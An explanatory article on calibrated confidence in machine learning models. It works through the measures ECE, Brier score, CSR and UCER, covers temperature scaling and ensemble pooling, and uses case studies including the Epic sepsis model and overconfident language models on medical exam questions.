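# Calibrated confidence as a safety tool: finding confident errors and combining models

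## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated?

A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted events happen. For example, a meteorologist's forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of those days. The idea has long been used in weather forecasting and statistics, and it applies to machine learning because many models attach a probability to each answer. An image classifier might label a photograph "giraffe" with a probability of 0.92, and a language model can answer a question and give a 90% probability that its answer is correct.

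The probability a model gives that its own answer is correct is its *confidence*. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition like this:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence p, the share that are correct is p. It is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy on the same predictions, and underconfident if it is lower. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate why calibration is useful with a system that reads eye scans. A doctor would probably order different tests for a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease than for one with a 30% chance, but a plain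 yes-or-no classifier would call both of them healthy.

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Ideally, a model's probability would be right for each input, but Dietterich (2024) points out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* that nobody can check this without several examples that match the input exactly. In practice, researchers group inputs that received the same confidence and count how many the model got right, so calibration doesn't guarantee that the confidence is right for any single input. This definition also covers only the answer the model picked. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023) give a stricter version in *Calibration of Neural Networks* that also requires the probabilities of all the other possible labels to be right.

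A classifier's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any label. The network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible label, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. For language models, confidence can be measured in several ways. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared three measures in five small open models of the Qwen2.5 family: the confidence the model stated when asked, the output of a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations, and the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with the other two measures (0.09), and it barely correlated with itself when the researchers changed the format of the request. In 87% of responses the models put their confidence at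 90 or more out of 100, yet they passed on about a quarter of those same questions when the researchers allowed passing and penalized errors. A claim that a language model is calibrated is therefore incomplete without saying how its confidence was measured.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A calibrated forecaster can be useless. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a city, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated over the year, but they don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Dietterich's *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* gives the same example for a classifier. If 70% of the data belong to one class, a program that always predicts that class with probability 0.7 has no calibration error.

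The base-rate forecaster lacks *discrimination*, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it more simply as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking scores 1. The base-rate forecaster produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

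Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of answers that are right, regardless of the model's confidence in them. A model that is right 95% of the time but gives every answer 99.9% confidence is accurate but overconfident. A model that is right only 55% of the time can still be calibrated if its confidence is 55%. Terms vary across the field. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, also treat these as separate questions, but they use "discrimination" for measures that depend on a cut-off, such as precision and recall, and call the ordering of scores "ranking".

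### Measuring calibration: one example

Suppose a model makes 200 predictions. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 80 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 of those are right.

A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence. Since real models produce many confidence values, the analyst usually sorts predictions into bins, say ten of equal width, and draws one point or bar per bin. A calibrated model's points follow the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence, as *CALIBER* (2026) explains for its own plots. In the example, the point at (0.6, 0.6) is on the diagonal and the point at (0.9, 0.8) is below it. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

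The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, compresses the diagram into a single number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In this example, the weighted average gap is ½ × |0.8 − 0.9| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05. This measure has several weaknesses, including that the result depends on how one draws the bins.

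The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, each of the 80 correct answers costs (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each of the 20 wrong ones costs 0.9² = 0.81, which makes 17 in all. At 0.6, the 60 correct answers cost 0.16 each and the 40 wrong ones 0.36 each, which makes 24. The total of 41 over 200 predictions gives 0.205. (Vasilev and D'yakonov, like many others, sum the squares over every class instead of scoring only the chosen answer. Brier scores from different papers are comparable only if the definition is the same.)

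The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. It therefore depends on both calibration and discrimination, and Dietterich shows how to split the score into a part for each. The first part is the squared calibration gap averaged over the bins, here ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. The second, which he calls refinement, is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the bins, here ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.24 = 0.200. Refinement is small when the cases in each bin are either nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

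We can compare the original model with a base-rate forecaster who makes the same predictions but gives all 200 a confidence of 0.7, and with a version of the model that has its 0.9 confidence corrected to 0.8.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (0.9 and 0.6) | 70% | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| Base rate (0.7 throughout) | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Corrected model (0.8 and 0.6) | 70% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |

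The base-rate forecaster has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the original model, but only the original model's confidence helps identify which answers to doubt. The correction removes the calibration error without changing how answers rank by confidence.

Ghosh and colleagues found this pattern in real language models. They had all three signals for 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly. On these questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and agreement between samples had an ECE of 0.070. Stated confidence had the better ECE because it stayed close to the base rate after the researchers mapped it to probabilities. But agreement between samples had twice the *resolution*, which measures how much accuracy in the different bins varies around the overall accuracy, and a lower Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

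A post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, co-written by Hendrycks, advises safety researchers against using the Brier score as their main measure of calibration, because it improves whenever a model simply becomes more accurate. That is a fair point when testing whether a method fixed overconfidence. But someone deciding which answers to send to a human also needs to know how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which ECE doesn't measure.

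### Temperature scaling

Adjusting a trained model's probabilities with labelled data it was not trained on goes by the name of *recalibration*. The best-known method is *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues brought to neural network classifiers. It divides all of the model's logits by one number T before the softmax:

probability of label k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_k is the logit for label k. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards each other and lowers confidence; a temperature below 1 sharpens them. One chooses T to minimise the log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label) on the held-out data. In their 2017 experiments, this single number cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes.

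Dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change which one is largest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same and only its confidence changes. With two possible answers, the ranking of cases by confidence also stays the same, and so does the AUC.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, though it doesn't change the model's answers. Suppose one input has logits 10, 9 and 0, and another has 1.8, 0 and 0. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75. At T = 2 they are 0.62 and 0.55, so a reviewer who checks answers in order of confidence would check these two in the opposite order.

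A single temperature also cannot correct every pattern of error. If the 200 predictions above come from a two-option task, the best temperature is about 1.54. It lowers 0.9 to 0.81, which is nearly right, but it also lowers 0.6, which was already right, to 0.57. The ECE falls from 0.05 to only 0.02.

### Ensembles and pooling

An *ensemble* is a set of models whose outputs are combined into one prediction, and the rule for combining them is called *pooling*. The two most important rules both need each model's probability for the same event. If one model answers "yes" with confidence 0.8 and another answers "no" with confidence 0.7, their probabilities of "yes" are 0.8 and 0.3.

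Averaging is the simpler rule, and Rudner and Toner build it into their definition of ensembling. For N models:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

If two models both assign a probability of 0.8, their average is 0.8, and if one assigns 0.8 and the other 0.3, their average is 0.55. An average can never be more extreme than the most extreme probability in it.

The other rule adds *log-odds*. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Starting from even odds, the rule is:

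log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + log(p_N / (1 − p_N))

Adding log-odds multiplies the odds. Two models at 0.8 now give odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, and the models at 0.8 and 0.3 give 0.63. If the event did not start at even odds, each model's figure already includes the starting odds, so the sum has to be corrected to count them only once. Independent evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, so this rule suits models that each have information the others lack. If two models learned the same thing from the same data, the rule counts their evidence twice. The two rules can thus turn identical inputs into 80% or 94%, and neither result is reliable if the models' original probabilities were poorly calibrated.

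### Why safety researchers want it

The safety argument for calibration is that it helps people oversee AI systems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for the field, notes that human monitors need to know when to trust a deployed system and when to override it. This knowledge lets them stop many failures before they do harm. Without it, they may defer to the system too readily and give it too much control. A model that expresses its uncertainty accurately shows them what it can and cannot handle. The paper adds that models at the time were often overconfident.

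*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing existential risks from AI, compares a model's stated uncertainty to the dials in a chemical plant. If the dials are uncalibrated, operators may learn to ignore them, even when they correctly warn of danger.

The comparison is good and can be taken further. A dial that always reads ten degrees high is easy to fix, much as recalibration fixes steady overconfidence. A dial stuck at the plant's average temperature, like the base-rate forecaster, is right on average but would miss every emergency. Overseers need discrimination as well as calibration, but the argument as stated requires only calibration.

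The safety argument for calibration also rests on reasoning and analogy rather than on a measured fall in accidents. It assumes that someone reads the model's confidence estimates and has the time and authority to act on them, and that the model stays calibrated on the inputs it meets in use. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call calibration on data unlike the training data the greater challenge. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* post lists a further objection, without necessarily endorsing it, that calibration helps operators and inspectors but does not directly reduce the hazards inside the model.

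Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, argues for the same goal on ordinary engineering grounds. The first of his four reasons for wanting calibrated probabilities is that they support rational decisions. Someone who knows the probability of each outcome and the loss from each mistake can choose the action with the lowest expected loss, including asking a person. Suppose an error carries a loss of 10 and asking carries a loss of 1.5. At a confidence of 0.9, the expected loss from accepting the model's answer is 1, so accepting looks better. But in the worked example, only 80 of the 100 answers given at that confidence were right. Accepting all of them produces a total loss of 200, compared with 150 for asking every time.

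His second reason is that people understand a figure like 0.8 better when predictions given that figure are right about 80% of the time. The third is that components are easier to integrate when they work with calibrated probabilities, for instance when a machine has to combine data from several sensors or evidence from different sources. The fourth is that calibration can improve accuracy. In one of his examples, calibrating a simple classifier raised its accuracy from 0.64 to 0.79. Temperature scaling could not have done this, because it never changes an answer.

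These arguments lead to two uses of calibration for safety. One is finding *confident errors*, the wrong answers a model gives with high confidence, which an overseer is least likely to question. The other is combining several models into one prediction whose probability people can act on.

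## How does miscalibration hide failure, and how can a good score hide it too?

A model can give misleading scores for years before anyone compares them with what happened. A sepsis alarm in American hospitals is one well-documented example.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported fairly good discrimination, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

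In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model, using records of 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical center between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 6.6%. The AUC was only 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to give antibiotics in time.

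The researchers also plotted the model's calibration and judged it poor. When the model raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The study's figures imply that sepsis occurred in 5.4% of hospitalizations without an alert, so staff learned very little from the absence of one. A calibrated model with such weak discrimination would have given most patients a risk close to the 6.6% average, and staff could have seen from the scores alone how poorly it separated patients with sepsis from those without.

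Singh traced the difference from Epic's figures to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model partly learned to predict what doctors had already noticed. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalizations at the same center in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they counted only those up to when the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun tests or treatment. With those scores excluded, about 5% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, the same rate as among all patients.

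*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found problems at two county emergency departments, where in 2023 the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. According to Epic, 731 hospitals in 95 organizations had the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

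The new version's scores still mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Only 25% of the patients Emory flagged at that threshold had sepsis, so a doctor who read a score of 37 as a 37% chance would have overestimated the risk. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that Epic's score isn't an absolute probability. A reader couldn't tell that from its scale of 0 to 100.

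Tuttle and colleagues also found that the new version's results depend heavily on how performance is measured. In the Tufts hospitals around Boston, a version without local adjustment had an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's peak score. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly measure reflects how clinicians experience the model, since they see alerts as they arrive.

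### Confident guesses in a game with hidden pieces

Hospital records are an imperfect guide to who had sepsis and when, but game software can log the right answer exactly. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) used a variant of chess in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent". The king starts as the Regent, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly pass that status to another piece. On every turn, a language model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was the Regent. It played against a simple program with fixed rules.

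Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model, played 80 games. It captured 62 pieces that it had named as the Regent with more than 50% confidence, and only 1 of them was the Regent. On captures in the first batch of games, its Brier score was 0.145, compared with 0.020 for a baseline that spread its probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces. The confident captures accounted for 99.3% of that difference, and for 98.7% in a second batch, but were only 62 of the 394 captures that Joshi scored.

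Part of this concentration arises because the Brier score squares each error. With 16 pieces on the board, an even spread of probability puts about 0.06 on each. A wrong guess at 0.06 adds 0.004 to the total, while a wrong guess at 0.7 adds 0.49. A few confident errors will therefore account for most of almost any Brier score.

The task may also have been close to impossible. Even a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state did not reliably beat spreading probability evenly against this opponent. The result is therefore a poor test of how well the model reasons about hidden pieces, but still good evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated player in that position would have spread its probability widely.

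It is less clear that the errors were specific to the moment of capture. Joshi argues that a generally overconfident model would look bad everywhere, while this one went wrong mainly when it acted. But Joshi also scored the model's beliefs on every turn after the Regent could first move, and they were worse than the even spread there too. Other models did better, though the samples were very small. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 confident captures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8.

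Looking only at wins and losses can hide a bad belief. In one game, Flash-Lite gave a 70% chance that the Regent was on one square, 20% that it was on another, and 0% that it was on a third. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, so the model won.

### How an average hides a fault

A good calibration score can hide a failure in much the same way. Suppose a model that reads X-rays gives 5,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.99. The model is right on every X-ray in a group of 4,900. The other 100 come from an older type of scanner, and it is right on only half of those. In total, 4,950 of the 5,000 answers are right, which is exactly 99%. The ECE is therefore 0, which hides the model's 50% error rate on X-rays from the older scanner.

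The Brier score is 0.0099 both for this model and for one whose 50 errors fall at random among all the images. No measure that uses only the model's confidence and whether each answer was right can distinguish the two models, because those values are the same for both. Finer bins don't help either, since every answer has the same confidence.

The fault appears only when someone splits the predictions by scanner, and finding the right split can take a separate search. After the split, the model is underconfident by 0.01 on the 4,900 images and overconfident by 0.49 on the 100. The average size of the two gaps, weighted by number of images, is still only about 0.02, which would pass for good calibration in most papers.

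The model in this example is perfectly calibrated, but only while the mix of images stays the same. If another hospital takes half its images with the older scanner, only 75% of the answers given with 0.99 confidence will be right.

### Other weaknesses of ECE

Calibration errors at different confidence levels can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.92 and gets 98 of them right, then gives another 100 a confidence of 0.98 and gets 92 right. Its more confident answers are less reliable. But with ten bins of equal width, all 200 answers fall into the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups separate and the same model's ECE is 0.06.

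Narrower bins can inflate ECE, because each bin holds fewer predictions and its accuracy varies more by chance. ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error, so even a perfectly calibrated model will almost never score zero. If such a model makes 200 predictions, spread evenly over ten bins from 0 to 1, its ECE will average about 0.07. With twenty bins it will average about 0.10. With 20,000 predictions in ten bins, it will average about 0.007. An ECE of 0.07 from a small test could therefore come from a badly calibrated model or a perfectly calibrated one.

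ECE also gives little weight to rare confident errors. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that it treats a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy the same at any confidence. At 0.55 confidence, that gap means the model is wrong 50% of the time instead of 45%, but at 0.95 it means the model is wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%, twice as often as its confidence implies. The second gap is much worse for someone who relies on the model only when it is very confident.

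A confidence of 0.999999 implies one error in a million answers. A model that gives 10,000 answers that confidence and gets one wrong makes errors a hundred times as often as its confidence implies, but its ECE is only 0.0001. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove more generally that for any test set of N predictions with at least one wrong answer, some confidence values make the ECE smaller than 1/N and the overconfidence, on their own measure, arbitrarily large.

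They also argue that ECE fails to detect confident errors because most predictions fall in the low-confidence bins. That assumption about the bins doesn't hold for many language models, including the ones Ghosh and colleagues tested, which usually stated very high confidence. The mathematical result doesn't depend on it.

### Alternatives to ECE

Researchers have proposed many replacements, and each fixes only some of these problems. The simplest is *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin, which Guo and colleagues reported alongside ECE. It exposes a badly calibrated bin no matter how few predictions the bin contains, but this also makes it very sensitive to chance. If a bin contains a single answer, given with 0.95 confidence and wrong, the maximum error is 0.95.

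*Class-wise calibration error* covers the probabilities of all the labels. For each label, the analyst bins the probabilities the model gave it, compares them with how often that label was correct, and averages the gaps over the labels. A skin-lesion classifier might be overconfident when it answers "benign" and underconfident when it answers "malignant". The two errors can cancel in the ECE, but class-wise error measures them separately. It misses faults that aren't specific to a label, like the older scanner. With a thousand possible labels, most of the probabilities are close to zero, so the average error looks small even when the important probabilities are wrong.

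*Debiased* estimates correct for small samples. Noise makes the squared gap in a bin too large on average, so these estimates subtract the expected excess, which is estimated from the data and depends on the number of predictions. For 100 answers at 0.9 confidence with 80 right, the squared gap is 0.01 and the estimated noise is 0.8 × 0.2 / 99, or about 0.0016, which leaves 0.0084. The correction allows a fairer comparison of models tested on different numbers of questions, but it doesn't account for errors that cancel within a bin.

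*Kernel* estimates replace the bins with a moving average. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 0.9, the analyst averages over all the answers but gives more weight to those with confidence close to 0.9. The result no longer jumps when an answer crosses the edge of a bin. But the analyst still has to choose the average's width, and a wide average lets opposite errors cancel, as a wide bin does.

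Another approach is to ask how much of the apparent error could be due to chance. Martin-Maroto and colleagues describe TCE, which uses a statistical test to estimate the percentage of predictions that are provably miscalibrated. Miscalibration is hard to prove with a small test set, so a low TCE may only mean there was too little data.

### Measures aimed at confident errors

Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose the *Calibrated Size Ratio*, or CSR, which weights each wrong answer by how unlikely the model's confidence made it:

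CSR = (1 / N) × Σ over wrong answers of 1 / (1 − confidence)

CSR needs no bins: it counts each error at confidence c as 1/(1 − c) and averages over all answers. An error at 0.9 therefore counts as 10, and an error at 0.99 counts as 100. If the model is calibrated, a share of 1 − c of its answers at confidence c are wrong, so the average is 1. A CSR of 10 means we would expect a calibrated model to make these errors only in a test set ten times as large.

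Overconfidence and underconfidence can still cancel out in the CSR. If a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 20 wrong, then gives 100 at 0.6 and gets none wrong, its CSR is exactly 1. The formula also doesn't work at a confidence of exactly 1, which language models often state.

The researchers tried CSR on 15 datasets using XGBoost, a widely used program that builds ensembles of decision trees. They compared its raw probabilities with two kinds of recalibration: Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve to held-out data, and isotonic regression, which fits a staircase that never goes down. The CSR was more than one standard deviation above 1 on 6 of the 15 datasets with raw probabilities, on 3 with Platt scaling and on 11 with isotonic regression. If every held-out answer on the top step was right, isotonic regression sets the confidence for that step to exactly 1,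 and a later error at that confidence receives an enormous penalty.

About 2 of 15 perfectly calibrated models would be more than one standard deviation above 1 by chance, so the Platt scaling result is unremarkable. The isotonic regression result is much stronger, because 10 of the 15 datasets were also more than three standard deviations above 1. Recalibration had made the worst errors worse, even though people use it to make probabilities safer to act on.

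The researchers convert the number of standard deviations into what they call a risk probability, which needs careful reading. It measures how surprising the errors would be if the model were calibrated, not the probability that the model is overconfident. It also relies on a normal approximation that can fail badly when errors are rare. For the model with one error in 10,000, the approximation puts the result almost ten standard deviations above 1, which would be practically impossible by chance. But a calibrated model would make at least one such error about 1% of the time.

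CSR doesn't measure discrimination, so Martin-Maroto and colleagues pair it with *confidence-weighted accuracy*, the share of the model's total confidence that went to correct answers. This score equals ordinary accuracy when the model gives every answer the same confidence, and it is higher when the model gives its correct answers more confidence. A high score doesn't rule out overconfidence. Isotonic regression had the highest average score on this measure.

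Counting confident errors is more direct. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) defines the *Unsafe Confident Error Rate* (UCER) as the number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, divided by the number of all answers. UCER is easy to understand and needs no bins, but it isn't strictly a measure of calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer with 0.9 confidence has a UCER of 10%, while a model that gives every answer with 0.79 confidence has a UCER of 0 even if all its answers are wrong.

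The table applies four measures to the examples so far, using ten bins of equal width where a measure needs them.

| Predictions | ECE | Maximum error | CSR | UCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 0.9 (80 right) and 100 at 0.6 (60 right) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 200 at 0.7 (140 right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 100 at 0.92 (98 right) and 100 at 0.98 (92 right) | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 5% |
| 10,000 at 0.999999 (all but one right) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01% |
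| 5,000 at 0.99 (4,950 right, all errors from one scanner) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% |

CSR detects the two cases in the middle of the table that ECE misses. UCER is almost zero for the single extreme error because it counts every error above the threshold equally. None of the measures shows that the 50 errors in the last row come from the same scanner.

### A clinical test of confident errors

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried UCER on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with five language models that are all old by now. The models chose one of four options and stated their confidence. In one experiment, the researchers added warnings to the questions, ranging from a note that some details might be incomplete to advice to answer cautiously if uncertain. In the other, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and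 counted only that option as correct.

| | Original questions: accuracy | ECE | UCER | Correct option removed: abstained | ECE | UCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 0.04 | 3% | 19% | 0.60 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 0.12 | 18% | 38% | 0.49 | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 0.19 | 25% | 37% | 0.49 | 42% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 75% | 0.17 | 22% | 16% | 0.81 | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 0.49 | 50% | 24% | 0.76 | 76% |

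On the original questions, GPT-5 and GPT-4o were about four percentage points apart in accuracy, but GPT-4o made five times as many confident errors. About 83% of GPT-4o's wrong answers had a confidence of 0.8 or more, compared with about 20% of GPT-5's. For Mistral, the share was 99%, so a reader could catch almost none of its errors by looking for low stated confidence.

The researchers conclude that the warnings made no meaningful difference. Average confidence barely moved and accuracy stayed steady, although the paper's abstract reports a drop in accuracy. But the strongest warning cut GPT-4o mini's UCER from 25% to 16%, while its ECE only fell from 0.19 to 0.18. Perhaps the model became more cautious where it mattered, or perhaps some answers only moved from just above 0.8 to just below it. Results at several thresholds would help settle this.

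When the correct option is removed, which model did best depends on which of the two measures is used. GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o and had a higher ECE, but it had less than half the UCER, because it usually gave its wrong answers a confidence below 0.8. GPT-5 is therefore the safer of the two if a doctor reviews every answer below that threshold, but GPT-4o is safer if nobody looks at the confidence, because it gives fewer wrong answers.

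Some of GPT-5's high ECE may not reflect danger. Its ECE of 0.60 is larger than the 0.50 difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, which is possible only if it was underconfident in some bins. Abstentions were the only answers that counted as correct, so it must have abstained with low confidence in some cases. Such abstentions raise ECE but pose little threat to patients.

The experiment's design probably exaggerates how badly the models did at abstaining. Removing the correct option doesn't remove any information from the case, so a doctor who knew the answer might reasonably hesitate to call the information insufficient. They would want to reply "none of these", which wasn't an option. The figures for LLaMA-3 are also inconsistent, because they show more confident errors (83%) than errors of any kind (80%). Its errors and abstentions add up to only 95%, so the researchers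 may have counted unreadable answers in one figure and not the other.

UCER also depends on which kind of confidence one uses. When the correct option was missing, LLaMA-3 stated an average confidence of 0.97, but the average probability of its chosen option, calculated from its logits, was 0.28. With an average that low, at most 35% of its answers could have had a probability of 0.8 or more, so using these probabilities would have given a UCER of at most 35% for the same answers, instead of 83%.

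## Why are models confidently wrong?

Classifiers and language models usually begin training with the log loss, which is lowest when the model gives high probability to the right label or next word. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data the model with the lowest loss would be perfectly calibrated. Models become overconfident because they train on limited data and users give them inputs that differ from that data. Language models also go through later training stages that reward something other than accurate probabilities.

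### Training past the right answer

Suppose a network sorts images into two classes, and for one training image the logit of the right class is 2 higher than the other logit. The network's confidence is 0.88 and its loss is 0.13. The answer is already right, but if training doubles both logits, the confidence rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. However large the logits get, scaling them up further lowers the loss.

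This does no harm on the training images if the network classifies them all correctly, because a confidence near 1 matches its accuracy there. The table shows what happens if the same network is right on only 75% of new images and gives every image the same confidence.

| Gap between the logits | Confidence | Loss on training images | Loss on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
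| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 2.00 |

Training pushes the network down the table, but the loss on new images is lowest in the first row, where confidence equals accuracy.

Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in 2017 in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. Partway through training, the log loss on test images began to rise while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities were getting worse even as it chose labels more accurately, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept training.

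They also found that ECE grew as networks became deeper and wider. It shrank with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept shrinking well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Both results fit the explanation, since a larger network can more easily fit every training image and weight decay discourages large logits. ECE also rose with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to speed up training, but the reason is less clear. The researchers said they could not claim that any of these factors caused the miscalibration. The explanation does account for the success of temperature scaling, because if training has inflated all the logits by a similar factor, dividing them by one number corrects most of the overconfidence.

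Guo's results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew larger and more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that some of the newest and most accurate were also among the best calibrated. The best-calibrated families included Vision Transformers, which apply a design from language models to images, and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that most earlier image networks used.

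The older pattern persisted within most families: larger models had somewhat higher ECE, and longer pre-training made models more accurate but worse calibrated. But size and training data couldn't explain the differences between families. One network had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling whether it was pre-trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters but don't identify which aspects of it improve calibration.

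### Unfamiliar inputs

A network can also be well calibrated on data like its training set but badly calibrated on other data. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2020), Li and Hoiem trained a classifier to label faces as male or female using only people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on children and older people. They ran similar tests with cat and dog breeds that were not in the training data, and with unseen species of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians.

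| Task | Error, familiar | Error, unfamiliar | ECE, familiar | ECE, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 2.8% | 14.7% | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.087 |
| Cat or dog | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.060 |
| Type of animal | 10.4% | 29.1% | 0.048 | 0.187 | 0.118 |

The models made more errors on unfamiliar images, as expected. The danger is that their confidence did not fall enough to match. When the face classifier was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times as likely to be wrong about a person from an unfamiliar age group as about one from a familiar age group. In a fourth task, where both the familiar and unfamiliar photographs came from Flickr, expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.005 to 0.010.

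Li and Hoiem argue that networks can be confidently wrong because training constrains their probabilities only for inputs like those in the training data. For example, in a classifier that adds up weighted features, an input with twice as much of every feature as a typical example has twice the logit, which raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.98. The classifier is then more confident about the strange input than about the typical one, even if no training example looked anything like the strange input.

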